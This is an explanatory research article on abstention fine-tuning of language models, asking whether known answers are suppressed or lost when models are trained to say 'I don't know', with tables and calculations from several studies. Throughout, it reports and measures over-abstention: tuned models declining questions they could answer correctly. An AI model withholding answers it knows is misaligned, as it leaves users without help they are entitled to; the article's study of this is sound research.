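# Are Known Answers Suppressed or Lost After Abstention Fine-Tuning?

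## What is the difference between withholding an answer and losing it?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, can answer many factual questions without looking anything up. They also answer questions when they lack the relevant information, and these invented answers read as smoothly as the correct ones. One remedy is abstention fine-tuning, which uses examples, preferences or rewards to further train a model to decline questions it would probably get wrong. This partly works, but the tuned models often also decline questions they used to answer correctly, a problem researchers call over-abstention or over-refusal.

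ParaRel, a collection of short factual questions, includes "Which country is Georgi Parvanov a citizen of?" Suppose a model answered "Bulgaria" ten times out of ten before abstention fine-tuning and now replies "I don't know". The training may have left the association between Parvanov and Bulgaria intact and changed only whether the model states it. Or it may have damaged the association, so that the model would produce "Romania" if pressed for an answer. The reply is the same in both cases. The difference matters in practice because an intact answer might come back with a different prompt, while a damaged one has to come from new training, a search tool or an older copy of the model.

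### Where the answer sits

A model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and no single entry in it reads "Parvanov: Bulgaria". In pre-training, the long first stage, the model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. This adjusts the weights until "Bulgaria" becomes a likely continuation of the question. Fine-tuning then adjusts the same weights further, with far less text and a narrower aim.

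*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) describes a rough split in which a model learns facts during pre-training, while fine-tuning shapes when it answers, in how much detail and how confidently. Fine-tuning adds new facts poorly because a model needs to see a fact many times to learn it reliably, and fine-tuning datasets are small.

On that account, abstention training should change how a model answers and mostly leave its facts alone. But a procedure that is bad at adding facts may still damage old ones, since habits and facts share the same weights. In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 8,000 trivia questions, all with correct answers and none with abstentions. On 1,000 easy questions that the model had previously answered correctly, accuracy fell to 87.7%, a drop that abstention cannot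 explain.

### How models learn to decline

Most methods first test the model before abstention fine-tuning and sort questions by whether it gets them right.

The supervised approach turns the sorted questions into examples for the model to imitate. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) put each training question to the starting model once and compared the reply with the reference answer. Matches went into a "certain" set and mismatches into an "uncertain" set. In the main version of the method, every example keeps its correct answer, followed by "I am sure" for the certain set or "I am unsure" for the uncertain set. A variant replaces the answers to uncertain questions with one of sixteen stock phrases, such as "It is not known." Only this variant produces a bare refusal like the one in the Parvanov example. A model trained with the main version still states an answer and adds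 a warning, so the question of whether the answer was withheld or lost does not arise.

For their method, honesty fine-tuning, Yang and colleagues sampled ten replies per question instead of one. In their simplest version, a question counts as known if at least one of the ten replies is right. The model is then trained to give one of its own correct replies to a known question and a fixed apology to any other. Another version turns each of the ten replies into a separate training example and replaces the wrong ones with the apology. A question with nine right replies and one wrong then appears nine times with its answer and once with the apology, so the model is trained to abstain occasionally even on questions it nearly always gets right. The mix of examples also varies between studies. Yang and colleagues drew from a pool with equal numbers of questions the model had got right and wrong,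 whereas Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, used four "I don't know" examples for every answered one.

Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Limits*, a survey of abstention research, describe several studies that use direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model on pairs of replies to make the better reply more probable relative to the worse one. When the model fails a question, "I don't know" is the better reply and the wrong answer is the worse one. When the model gets a question right, the correct answer is better than "I don't know", so training directly penalises needless refusals. Wen and colleagues judge that preference training can reduce the over-abstention that supervised examples cause. However, *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026), which summarises later work on abstention fine-tuning in general, still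 lists both excessive abstention and continued fabrication of answers among the results of such fine-tuning.

In reward-based training, the model writes its own replies and a program scores them. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) analyses the rule that gives +1 for a correct answer, a penalty for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Other schemes reward accurate statements of confidence. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, An and Xu (2025) sample ten answers and group them by meaning. They reward the model for adding "sure" to an answer that at least five samples share and "unsure" to a rarer one, and give a separate reward for being correct. They count "unsure" as an abstention, although here too the reply still includes the answer.

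### Suppression, loss and how to tell them apart

For any one question, the chance of a correct reply is a product:

P(correct reply) = P(the model attempts an answer) × P(the attempt is right)

Suppression, which some researchers call gating, lowers the first factor. The weights still hold the answer in usable form, but the model abstains instead of producing it. Loss lowers the second factor, because training has degraded or erased the stored information that produced the answer. Both can affect the same question, and loss can be partial.

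Some loss is visible without any special test. Suppose a tuned model faces 100 questions that the starting model answered correctly. It answers 60 correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 30, so its coverage, the share of questions it attempts, is 70%. The 10 errors suggest damage, or at least answers that were never very stable. Yang and colleagues attribute such changes from right to wrong to forgetting and exclude them from their score for excessive caution; An and Xu also count them separately from changes to abstention. The 30 refusals contain no answers to grade, so the second factor is unknown for them, and the model may still know all, some or none of those answers. Yang and colleagues named separating dishonesty from forgetting as a problem for later research.

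Three kinds of test can provide the missing evidence. The table lists the results to expect from each, including the case where the starting model never had the answer and merely guessed well.

| Test | Suppression | Loss | Lucky first guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | About as accurate as the starting model | Clearly less accurate; near guessing if the answer is gone | Near guessing, in both models |
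| Internal signals | Signs of the known answer persist | The signs weaken or vanish | Few signs in the starting model either |
| Light fine-tuning on other questions | Correct answers return quickly | Answers stay wrong until training supplies the fact again | No gain beyond guessing |

A forced-answer test asks the tuned model a question it declined, this time without letting it abstain, and grades the answer. The recovery rate is the share of withheld known answers that a test gets the model to give. In one experiment by Che and colleagues, a model almost stopped answering, but 94 to 97% of its forced answers were still correct, which is very clear evidence that the answers were suppressed rather than lost.

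Results closer to chance are harder to interpret. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) describes a similar test on models that had abstained because the prompt offered them an "Unknown" option. Without that option, they answered about 66% of the questions correctly, compared with 50% for blind guessing. That is well above chance, but a model that knew 32% of the answers and guessed the rest would get the same score. These models had not been fine-tuned to abstain, so the result only illustrates the logic of the test. A high score is strong evidence that the answers survive, but a low score could mean either that they are gone or that the new prompt failed to draw them out.

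Researchers can also examine a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a question, instead of relying on its response to a prompt. They do this with a probe, a small classifier trained to read information from those activations. Wen and colleagues list several studies in which probes predict whether a model's answer will be correct. If a probe still separates known from unknown questions after abstention fine-tuning, the model has kept some information, but that may not include the answer. The activations could still mark Parvanov as familiar after the model has lost his nationality, so a probe that recovers "Bulgaria" itself would be much stronger evidence that the answer survived.

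Light fine-tuning is a short run of further training, too small to teach the tested facts from scratch. It works as a test because, as Becker and colleagues point out, models learn facts slowly. If a few steps of training on unrelated questions bring "Bulgaria" back, the training can hardly have taught it, so the weights must have held it all along. The training examples have to leave out the tested facts, because otherwise the model could have learned the answer from them.

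### Answers that were never really there

Lucky guesses need their own column because common ways of sorting questions count many of them as knowledge. Under the one-in-ten standard of Yang and colleagues, a question that the model has only a 5% chance of answering correctly still passes as known 40% of the time (1 − 0.95^10). The problem is worse with multiple choice. Zhang and colleagues tested a small model, OpenLLaMA-3B, on MMLU, an exam-style set with four options per question. It scored between 21 and 25%, about what random picking would yield, so a single correct reply from it is almost no evidence of knowledge. After training with the replacement variant, the model attempted about 6% of the questions in subjects it had trained on and 2% in the others. Counting the correct answers it stopped giving as withheld facts would mean counting lucky guesses.

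An answerable question is not necessarily a known one, either. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark in which models receive retrieved documents along with each question, includes two models fine-tuned to abstain when the documents do not state the answer. The smaller declined 395 answerable questions, of which its starting model had answered 43% correctly. For the larger it was 401 questions and 52%. Roughly half of those refusals, then, gave up no correct answer at all. (Some of the correct answers may also have come from the documents instead of the weights.)

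A question therefore counts as known here if the starting model answers it correctly at a stated rate over repeated samples, and over-abstention means declining known questions. A tuned model's accuracy when forced to answer should be compared with that rate. If the starting model was right 60% of the time on a group of questions, a tuned model that also scores 60% when forced to answer them has lost nothing measurable, even though 40% of its answers are wrong.

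### When declining is the right call

Whether a model ought to answer such a question depends on what errors cost. Suppose a correct answer earns +1, an error costs L and abstaining earns 0. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−L) = (1 + L)p − L

Answering beats abstaining only when this is above zero, which means p > L/(1 + L). The value L/(1 + L) is the answer threshold. Che and colleagues call it Chow's threshold, after C. K. Chow's 1970 paper on when a recognition system should reject an input.

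The threshold is 0.5 when L = 1 and 0.8 when L = 4. A model that is right 60% of the time should answer when L = 1, because it gains an average of 0.2 points per answer. When L = 4, it loses an average of one point per answer. Over 100 such questions, it would gain 60 points for correct answers and lose 160 for errors, so it does better to decline them all. The 60 answers it would have got right are suppressed in the sense defined above, since the model could have produced them. Withholding them is still not a mistake, because the model can't give them without risking the 40 wrong ones unless it can tell them apart.

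The formula also gives the penalty that a training recipe implies, which is t/(1 − t) for a threshold of t. The one-in-ten standard of Yang and colleagues therefore suits a user for whom a wrong answer does only a ninth as much harm as a correct answer does good. When they raised the threshold, the model became more reliable and more conservative, as one would expect from the rule. A refusal that looks excessive by the one-in-ten standard can be right for a medical service where a wrong answer does serious harm.

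Even ten correct answers out of ten do not quite settle the Parvanov case under L = 4. A model with a true success rate of 0.74, below the threshold of 0.8, would answer all ten correctly about one time in twenty. Che and colleagues drew 256 forced answers per question before certifying that a model's accuracy on it was above the threshold.

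## How many known answers do models withhold after learning to abstain?

Counting withheld answers requires a list of what the model knew before abstention fine-tuning. Most studies build that list from far fewer than 256 replies per question, and some use only one. Depending on the number of replies used, the same tuned model can look mildly cautious or badly broken.

### Calling a question known

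The test of whether a model knows an answer that needs the least compute uses one greedy answer, which the model produces by choosing the most probable next word at every step. An and Xu call a question known if the starting model's greedy answer is right. Repeating the question adds no information because greedy decoding returns the same answer each time. A question that the model gets right 99% of the time when its answers are sampled will usually pass this test, but so will one it gets right 40% of the time if its other replies are scattered over a dozen wrong answers.

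Sampling can distinguish these two. The model picks each word at random in proportion to its probability, so its replies vary, and the share that are correct estimates how reliably it can answer the question correctly. The next table gives the chance that a question passes each of four possible tests.

| True success rate | One sampled answer | At least 1 right in 10 | At least 9 right in 10 | 10 right in 10 |
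|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 90% | over 99.9% | 74% | 35% |
| 99% | 99% | over 99.9% | 99.6% | 90% |

Yang and colleagues used the second test to label their training data. The third is close to the rule in *Deep Learning-based Method for Expressing Knowledge Boundary of Black-Box LLM* (2026), which sets the threshold for "know" at 90% accuracy and for "unknown" at 30%, with a separate class for questions in between. A strict test can also exclude questions the model usually answers correctly. A question that it gets right nine times in ten fails the ten-out-of-ten test about two times in three.

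Suppose a starting model answers 300 of 1,000 questions correctly 95% of the time and the other 700 correctly 20% of the time. After abstention fine-tuning, it declines all 700 weak questions and 30 of the 300 strong ones, which is close to ideal. If a question counts as known when a single sampled answer is correct, about 425 questions would count, 140 of them through luck, and the tuned model would appear to withhold 40% of what it knew. If at least one of ten sampled answers must be correct, the figure is 71%. If all ten must be correct, it is 10%, which is the true rate for the strong questions.

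*REIN* (2026) gives an upper bound on a model's success rate on a question when all K sampled answers are wrong. With confidence 1 − α, the rate is at most 1 − α^(1/K), or about 13% for 16 samples and 90% confidence. By the same reasoning, if all K answers are right, the rate is at least α^(1/K), so ten correct answers out of ten imply a success rate of at least 79% at the same confidence.

When repeated trials give mixed results, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the observed success rate is likely to be from the true one. *Easier to Judge than to Find* (2026), a study of how to choose examples for prompts, uses it this way. After T trials, the chance that the observed rate is off by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2Tε²). The study's 20 trials per question therefore estimate the success rate to within 0.3 at roughly 95% confidence, and getting to within 0.1 takes 185 trials. The typical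 error is smaller than this worst-case bound, but extra trials help little when a question's true rate is almost exactly at the cut-off.

### Six moves and three fractions

Once each question has a label, abstention fine-tuning can move it in one of six ways.

| | Tuned model correct | Tuned model wrong | Tuned model abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting model correct** | Kept | Broken | Withheld |
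| **Starting model wrong** | Corrected | Still wrong | Error avoided |

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) track all six cells in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*. An and Xu leave the "corrected" cell blank. Yang and colleagues add a third row for questions the starting model already declined.

This table gives three easily confused fractions. The first is coverage. The second is the share of the tuned model's abstentions that replaced a correct answer. The third is the share of the starting model's correct answers that the tuned model withholds, and only this one measures over-abstention directly.

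Coverage is the easiest measure to obtain and the least informative about knowledge. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight recent models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, with an option to abstain. When the correct answer was among the options, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained and ChatGPT Astra abstained 63% of the time. These are finished models with no earlier version to compare against, so Astra may have known the answers to most of the questions it abstained on, or to few of them.

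### The over-conservativeness score

Yang and colleagues gave the third fraction its first formal definition in this line of work, in 2023. Their over-conservativeness score is

withheld / (kept + broken + withheld)

with "correct" judged from one greedy answer. They tried four training recipes on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. On TriviaQA, the trivia collection that also supplied the training questions, the tuned models withheld between 10% and 16% of the answers the starting model had got right. On Non-AmbigQA, a set of clearly worded questions from Google searches, the range was 10% to 24%. The highest score on both sets belonged to the recipe that turns each of ten sampled replies into its own training example. A recipe that adds verbal statements of confidence withheld 11% of known answers at 7 and 13 billion parameters and 7% at 70 billion.

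Some of this caution may come from the prompt. Yang and colleagues used a prompt that allowed the models to apologise and decline, and they also tested the models with it before fine-tuning. The 7-billion-parameter model then declined 37% of the questions it otherwise answered correctly, so fine-tuning cut this model's over-abstention by more than two thirds. Newer models still show the effect of the prompt. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* reports that GPT-5.4-nano got 62% of one set of formal logic problems right when it had to answer, yet abstained on 69% when the prompt offered that option. It therefore abstained on at least half of the problems it had answered correctly. Several of the comparisons below use different prompts for the models before and after fine-tuning, so they do not fairly measure the effect of fine-tuning.

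The number of withheld answers a study reports also depends on how it detects refusals. Yang and colleagues counted any reply containing a phrase such as "I apologize" as an abstention, but their accuracy figure credits a correct answer even when an apology accompanies it. They also tested the tuned models on their 1,000 easy questions, which the starting model had written. For the recipe with the highest score, 94 replies counted as abstentions and 962 contained the right answer. At least 56 of the 94 must therefore have included the right answer, so the model had neither lost nor withheld it in those cases.

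### TruthRL and R-Tuning

The most complete recent figures come from Zhang, Wang and colleagues. They used three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, two from Alibaba's Qwen family and one Llama. They trained each model separately on three sets of factual questions: TriviaQA, Natural Questions (real Google searches) and PopQA, which includes many obscure people and works. The models had to answer from memory.

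After R-Tuning, coverage ranged from 15% for Qwen2.5 on PopQA to 74% for Llama on TriviaQA. Coverage here is the share of answers that the model did not mark as unsure. These figures overstate how much the models withheld, because the study used the main version of R-Tuning, in which even an abstention states an answer and then adds "I am unsure".

TruthRL, a reward-based method, produces refusals that contain no answer. It gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for an error. Of the questions the trained models declined, the starting model had got 84% wrong and 16% right, averaged over the nine combinations of model and question set.

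That 16% is a rough figure, with some errors that make it too high and others that make it too low. "Right" again means one greedy answer, so the figure includes lucky guesses and answers below the 50% threshold for answering that these rewards imply. The automatic grader makes the figure too low because it misses some correct answers. In a check against human judgments, it failed to credit 8 correct answers in a sample of 100 replies from the starting models, so some of the "errors" that TruthRL avoided were actually correct answers.

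Nor does 16% of the abstentions mean 16% of the known answers. The second quantity depends on how many questions the model declined and how many it had right to begin with:

share of correct answers withheld = (1 − c)(1 − G) / a

Here c is coverage, G is the share of abstentions that replaced a wrong answer, and a is the starting model's accuracy. We can calculate a from the study's breakdown of errors. The starting model's error rate, 1 − a, equals c × (error rate on attempted questions + net share of answers corrected) + (1 − c) × G. For Qwen3 on PopQA this is 0.201 × (0.315 + 0.012) + 0.799 × 0.890, or about 0.777, so the starting model answered 22.3% of the questions correctly. The trained model declined 80% of the questions, and 11% of those abstentions replaced a correct answer, which is 8.8% of the whole set. Dividing 8.8 by 22.3 gives 39%, the share of the starting model's correct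 answers that the trained model withheld. The same calculation works for the other eight combinations.

| Question set | Model | Starting accuracy | Coverage after TruthRL | Abstentions that had been right | Correct answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | 20% | 8% | 34% |
| PopQA | Qwen3-8B | 22% | 20% | 11% | 39% |
| PopQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 35% | 43% | 13% | 21% |
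| Natural Questions | Qwen2.5-7B | 33% | 51% | 13% | 19% |
| Natural Questions | Qwen3-8B | 37% | 50% | 15% | 20% |
| Natural Questions | Llama-3.1-8B | 51% | 77% | 22% | 10% |
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 73% | 14% | 6% |
| TriviaQA | Qwen3-8B | 67% | 78% | 16% | 5% |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 81% | 90% | 29% | 4% |

The cases rank in nearly opposite order in the last two columns. Llama on TriviaQA had the highest share of abstentions that replaced a correct answer, at 29%, but it declined so few questions that it withheld only 4% of its correct answers. Qwen2.5 on PopQA had the lowest share but withheld a third of its correct answers. Using 16% as the amount of knowledge withheld would therefore be wrong by a factor of two or more in several of these cases.

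The prompt may again explain part of the withholding, because the trained models, unlike the starting models, received a prompt that invited "I don't know."

### Outside the training questions

Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested each model on the kind of question it was trained on. An and Xu trained their models only on ParaRel, then tested them on ParaRel and other datasets. They report an accuracy and two combined scores for each method. If we assume that the tuned model learned no new answers, we can calculate the individual cells of the table of moves from these figures.

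Of the ParaRel questions they had known before R-Tuning, Llama 3 marked about 14% as "unsure" afterward and Qwen2.5 marked about 28%. On TriviaQA, the shares were about 51% for Llama 3 and 70% for Qwen2.5. The true shares would be somewhat higher if the training also taught the models some new answers.

Qwen2.5-7B appears in both studies. Its coverage on TriviaQA was 49% when R-Tuning used TriviaQA questions and about 17% when R-Tuning used only ParaRel. The training data may not account for the whole gap, because the prompts also differed (Zhang, Wang and colleagues had the model reason step by step). Still, the share of known answers a model withholds on questions like those in its training data seems to be a poor guide to the share it withholds on other questions.

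### Do models withhold the answers they knew best?

Withholding an answer is more serious if the starting model got it right every time than if it got it right half the time. Ideally, the results would sort withheld answers by the starting model's success rate over repeated samples. None of the scores above does this, but two comparisons come close.

Across the rows of the TruthRL table, the share of correct answers withheld falls almost steadily as starting accuracy rises, from 34–39% where the starting model got about a fifth of the questions right to 4% where it got four fifths right. We would expect this pattern if TruthRL mainly teaches models to withhold answers they were unsure of, because a correct greedy answer is more likely to have only narrowly beaten the alternatives on a set where the model is mostly wrong. But the comparison is between whole question sets, which also differ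 in subject and style.

The other comparison uses the 1,000 easy questions from Yang and colleagues. The starting model wrote each question and answer, the pair passed a check by ChatGPT, and the model then answered correctly again, so few of these can be lucky guesses. Models trained with the four recipes declined to answer between 4% and 9% of the questions. One recipe's rate of withholding correct answers fell from 24% on Non-AmbigQA to 9% here, and the simplest recipe's fell from 10% to 8%. Models seem less likely to withhold answers they know reliably, but the size of the difference depends on the recipe, and even these figures include some replies that gave the answer along with an apology.

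### Trust-Align

Among the tuned models in these studies that refuse outright, the two from *DeclineCraft* gave up the largest share of their correct answers. Both are Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and they use retrieved documents to answer the benchmark's questions about the video game Minecraft. A form of preference training called Trust-Align taught them to rely only on those documents.

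Both models became much better at declining questions without an available answer, with the smaller improving from 36% to 89% and the larger from 57% to 90%. But the smaller attempted only 43.6% of the 700 answerable questions and the larger only 42.7%, while all 40 general-purpose set-ups in the benchmark attempted at least 78.7%.

The starting models did only somewhat worse on the declined questions than on all answerable questions, scoring 43.2% and 52.4% compared with 49.1% and 57.9%. (A partly correct answer earns half a point.) About half of each starting model's points, 50% for the smaller and 52% for the larger, therefore came from questions that its tuned version declined. If the tuned models had picked answerable questions to decline at random, they would have lost 56% and 57% of those points, so they were hardly selective among answerable questions.

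The comparison is a little unfair to Trust-Align, because *DeclineCraft* also accepts answers from a model's own memory, which Trust-Align trained these models not to use. They were trained to refuse when the documents lack the answer. But the search system retrieved the passage containing the answer for 91% of the answerable questions, so missing documents can hardly explain why the models declined more than half of them.

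Comparing models under different prompts can be misleading, as a third model in the same benchmark shows. Abstain-R1, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with rewards to decline and to explain what information is missing, attempted 73.1% of answerable questions using its own prompt template. Its starting model attempted nearly all of them with the benchmark's standard prompt, a difference of about 25 points. Almost the entire difference came from the template, since the starting model attempted only 75.9% when given the Abstain-R1 template.

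### Why the counts fit both suppression and loss

These studies establish that over-abstention is real and sometimes severe. They say little about what became of the answers.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared TruthRL with a filter that left the starting models' weights unchanged. For each question, the filter sampled ten extra answers and withheld the original answer if the ten disagreed too much in meaning. They set it to decline exactly as many questions as TruthRL. On average, 15.4% of the answers it withheld were correct, compared with 15.7% for TruthRL. The filter cannot erase answers from a model, so suppression alone is enough to produce TruthRL's figure. But a model that had lost those answers and declined the questions for that reason would produce the same figure.

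Better answers on the questions a model still attempts do not rule out that it lost some known answers either. TruthRL improved the answers of every model, with a net gain of about 5 for every 100 questions attempted. This figure is the number of wrong answers that became right minus the number of right answers that became wrong, so it could mean five gained and none lost, or fifteen gained and ten lost.

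The Trust-Align models were less accurate than their starting models on the questions that the tuned models attempted. On the 305 questions that the smaller tuned model attempted, it scored 52.2%, while its starting model had scored about 57%. The larger tuned model scored 57.4% on the questions it attempted, down from about 65% for its starting model. The starting models' scores on all the questions they attempted were lower, at 50.3% for the smaller and 60.5% for the larger, because they attempted many more questions, including the slightly harder ones that the tuned models declined. Comparing those scores with the tuned models' scores therefore understates the loss in accuracy.

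That drop could come from damaged knowledge, poorer reading of the documents, or the models' refusal to add anything from memory to what the documents contain. It also covers only the questions that the tuned models still attempted. The 395 and 401 questions they declined have no answers to compare until someone makes the models answer them.

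## Why does training on "I don't know" spread to questions the model can answer?

In supervised abstention training, questions the starting model got right usually keep their answers, so nothing in the training data directly teaches the model to decline them. The over-abstention must come from how training on one question affects others. Zhu and colleagues identified two causes, static conflict and dynamic conflict, and designed a method called CRaFT to reduce both. Training with rewards spreads abstention differently.

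### Similar questions with opposite targets

Static conflict occurs when two questions produce nearly the same activations but have opposite targets. Zhu and colleagues illustrate it with two airports. When asked which city Chicago O'Hare International Airport is in, the starting model correctly answers "Chicago", so that remains the training target. The model also answers "Chicago" for Chicago Rockford International Airport, but the correct answer is Rockford, so the target becomes "I don't know". After training, the model declines the O'Hare question as well.

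To find such pairs, they used last-layer activations to match each "I don't know" example with the most similar example that had kept its answer. They counted a conflict if the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction, was above a cut-off such as 0.97. Conflicts were common in both Llama models they tested. This is not surprising, because correctness depends on the facts as well as on the model, so a confident "Chicago" can come from much the same activations whether it is right or wrong.

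A little algebra shows how the refusal spreads. Consider only the weights of the model's last layer, which turn the activations h into a score for each possible next word. One training step on question x changes the score of word v for another question x′ by

η × (t − p) × (h(x) · h(x′))

Here η is the learning rate, p is the probability the model currently gives to v after question x, and t is 1 if v is the target word and 0 otherwise. If the activations for the two airport questions are equally long and have a cosine similarity of 0.97, training on the Rockford question raises the score of "I", the first word of "I don't know", almost as much for O'Hare as for Rockford. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a study of models that refuse harmless requests as unsafe, uses a more general equation covering all the weights. In that equation, the spread depends on how similarly the two questions'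 outputs respond to changes in the weights.

Training on the O'Hare example pushes the model back towards "Chicago". If the model cannot tell a group of questions apart, its training error is lowest when the probability it gives "I don't know" matches the share of questions in the group with that target. With the four-to-one mix that Zhu and colleagues used, that probability would settle near 80%. A model that always gives its most probable reply would then decline every question in the group, including those it knew.

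*Purging the Gray Zone* held the training set at 20,000 examples and varied the share that kept their answers. With fewer answered examples, the tuned models gave fewer correct answers as well as fewer wrong ones. The effect was largest on TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science exam questions, where the models knew the most before tuning.

### Targets that go out of date

Dynamic conflict occurs because the model changes during training while its targets stay fixed. In the example from Zhu and colleagues, the question is how many Scottish league teams have names ending in "United". The starting model answers one, but the reference answer is three, so the target becomes "I don't know". Partway through training, the model may become able to answer "three", but it is still trained to decline.

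Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on 1,000 questions that it already answered correctly and confidently, then retested it on every question in the same dataset. On MMLU, the probability of the correct option rose for 69% of the 5,175 questions where it had been below 0.5. On TriviaQA, they measured the share of correct answers in ten samples. That share rose for only 12% of the 42,457 questions where it had been below 0.5, or 22.5% after fine-tuning on 8,000 questions.

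These figures count any rise, however small, so the model did not necessarily learn to answer 69% of the MMLU questions it had been failing. Of the questions that started at 0.5 or higher, only about 13% rose. Some had little room to improve, but a model that had become less confident in all its answers would show a similar pattern. The evidence is therefore weaker for dynamic conflict than for static conflict, especially on open questions.

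### Does CRaFT reduce over-abstention?

CRaFT filters the training examples in two steps. It first drops questions that the starting model usually gets wrong but whose answers improve in the trial run. From the rest, it keeps the known questions the model answers most consistently and the unknown ones it answers least consistently. This would probably remove confident errors such as "Chicago" for Rockford, and with them the conflict with O'Hare.

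The next table gives the results for Llama 3 as percentages of all test questions. "Plain abstention tuning" sorts examples only by whether the starting model answered them correctly.

| | MMLU correct | MMLU wrong | MMLU declined | TriviaQA correct | TriviaQA wrong | TriviaQA declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 66.8 | 33.1 | 0 | 66.8 | 33.2 | 0 |
| Starting model, invited to decline | 50.0 | 17.0 | 33.0 | 53.9 | 20.8 | 25.3 |
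| Fine-tuned with original answers only | 69.5 | 30.5 | 0 | 55.0 | 38.1 | 6.9 |
| Plain abstention tuning | 63.9 | 21.6 | 14.5 | 45.4 | 13.2 | 41.4 |
| CRaFT | 53.3 | 9.6 | 37.1 | 43.5 | 10.9 | 45.6 |

CRaFT made the model's attempted answers more reliable. On MMLU, 85% of them were right, compared with 75% after plain tuning. But the model gave fewer correct answers in total, as happened in seven of the eight comparisons across two models and four question sets. Zhu and colleagues present CRaFT as a remedy for over-abstention but do not report what share of known answers the model withholds after it, and on MMLU that share probably rose.

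They base their claim on a combined score, which rose from 20.4 to 34.0 on MMLU. If a is the starting model's accuracy, the score equals

share correct − share wrong × a/(1 − a)

The penalty for an error is a/(1 − a), so the answer threshold is a. On MMLU, a model scores higher on average if it declines any question it has less than a 67% chance of getting right. CRaFT is an improvement by that standard, but a user who can tolerate more errors might prefer plain tuning.

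The consistency filter on its own gives somewhat better evidence that removing conflicts lets a model give answers it knows. In all four comparisons on open questions, models trained with the filter gave more correct answers than models trained with plain tuning. For Llama 3 on TriviaQA, the figures were 49.1% and 45.4%. The filtered models also gave more wrong answers, and on multiple-choice questions the filter reduced the number of correct answers.

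*GRAIT* (2025), a follow-up to CRaFT, measures the spread more directly. For each unknown question, it calculates how training on "I don't know" would change the weights. The question gets a lower stability score if that change resembles the one that would make the model decline known questions.

### GeoDe and the gray zone

*Purging the Gray Zone* introduces GeoDe, a method that looks for ambiguous examples in the model's activations. The starting model first answers 10,000 TriviaQA questions. A probe then learns to separate the questions it got right from those it got wrong, using the final-layer activations at the last word of each question. (Another version reads them after the model has answered.) The probe draws a flat boundary through the space of activations, and the distance of a question with activations x from it is

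|w · x + b| / ‖w‖

where w and b are the probe's learned weights and offset. GeoDe measures this distance for the remaining training questions and keeps only the farthest 25%. Those on the known side get the reference answer as their target, and those on the other side get "I don't know".

The probe did little better than guessing near the boundary. For the nearest tenth of the questions, it ranked a random known question above a random unknown one less than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training on questions near the boundary also produced worse models. On TriviaQA, Qwen3-8B scored 77.6 for overall reliability after training on the farthest quarter of the questions and 73.2 after training on the nearest quarter. The two sets were the same size, so the amount of data cannot explain the gap.

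GeoDe also did better on most measures than the variant of R-Tuning that replaces answers with refusals. The score for answers combines the share of known questions answered correctly with the share of attempts that were right, so fewer errors alone can raise it. The study does not report the share of known answers withheld, but its scores and the starting models' accuracies set an upper limit. The actual share would equal this limit if no known answers had become wrong.

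| Model and question set | Answer score, R-Tuning | Answer score, GeoDe | Most withheld, R-Tuning | Most withheld, GeoDe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, TriviaQA | 77.3 | 80.9 | 34% | 29% |
| Llama 3, Natural Questions | 47.0 | 54.0 | 66% | 58% |
| Qwen3, TriviaQA | 75.8 | 77.7 | 29% | 28% |
| Qwen3, Natural Questions | 50.3 | 54.3 | 45% | 38% |

GeoDe therefore seems to reduce over-abstention modestly, and for Qwen3 on TriviaQA the improvement may come almost entirely from avoiding errors. When the models received documents containing the answer, those trained with GeoDe answered correctly 51.5% of the time, compared with 61.0% for those trained with R-Tuning.

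Much of the benefit may not require a probe. A version of R-Tuning that kept only questions the model got right in all ten attempts or in none had a reliability score of 76.2 with Qwen3 on TriviaQA. Ordinary R-Tuning scored 75.0, and the version of GeoDe that reads activations after the answer scored 75.6.

### Irrelevant documents

Besides conflicting targets, irrelevant retrieved documents can make models decline known questions. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) sampled each model's answers repeatedly to find which questions it could answer without documents, then asked those questions again with ten irrelevant documents. Before any abstention fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B declined 35.5% of its known questions when given these documents and none without them. Its weights were the same in both conditions, so the documents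 suppressed those answers.

Zhou and colleagues then compared R-Tuning with in-context fine-tuning, which includes documents in the training examples. One version used only irrelevant documents and trained the model to answer if it knew the answer and decline otherwise. Another used only relevant documents and trained it to always answer. The table shows how the models responded to the known questions when all ten documents were irrelevant. The correct share is calculated from the other two shares.

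| Training | Declined | Wrong | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | 50.0% | 14.5% |
| R-Tuning | 67.8% | 18.4% | 13.8% |
| In-context, irrelevant documents | 27.0% | 15.8% | 57.2% |
| In-context, relevant documents | 0% | 34.2% | 65.8% |

R-Tuning nearly doubled the refusals, but the share of correct answers hardly changed. Most of the added refusals replaced wrong answers that the irrelevant documents had caused. The model trained only on relevant documents stopped refusing altogether, even when it did not know the answer. Training with irrelevant documents kept some useful refusals, but when one of the ten documents contained the answer, that model refused 17% of its known questions, compared with 7% for the R-Tuned model and none for the untrained model.

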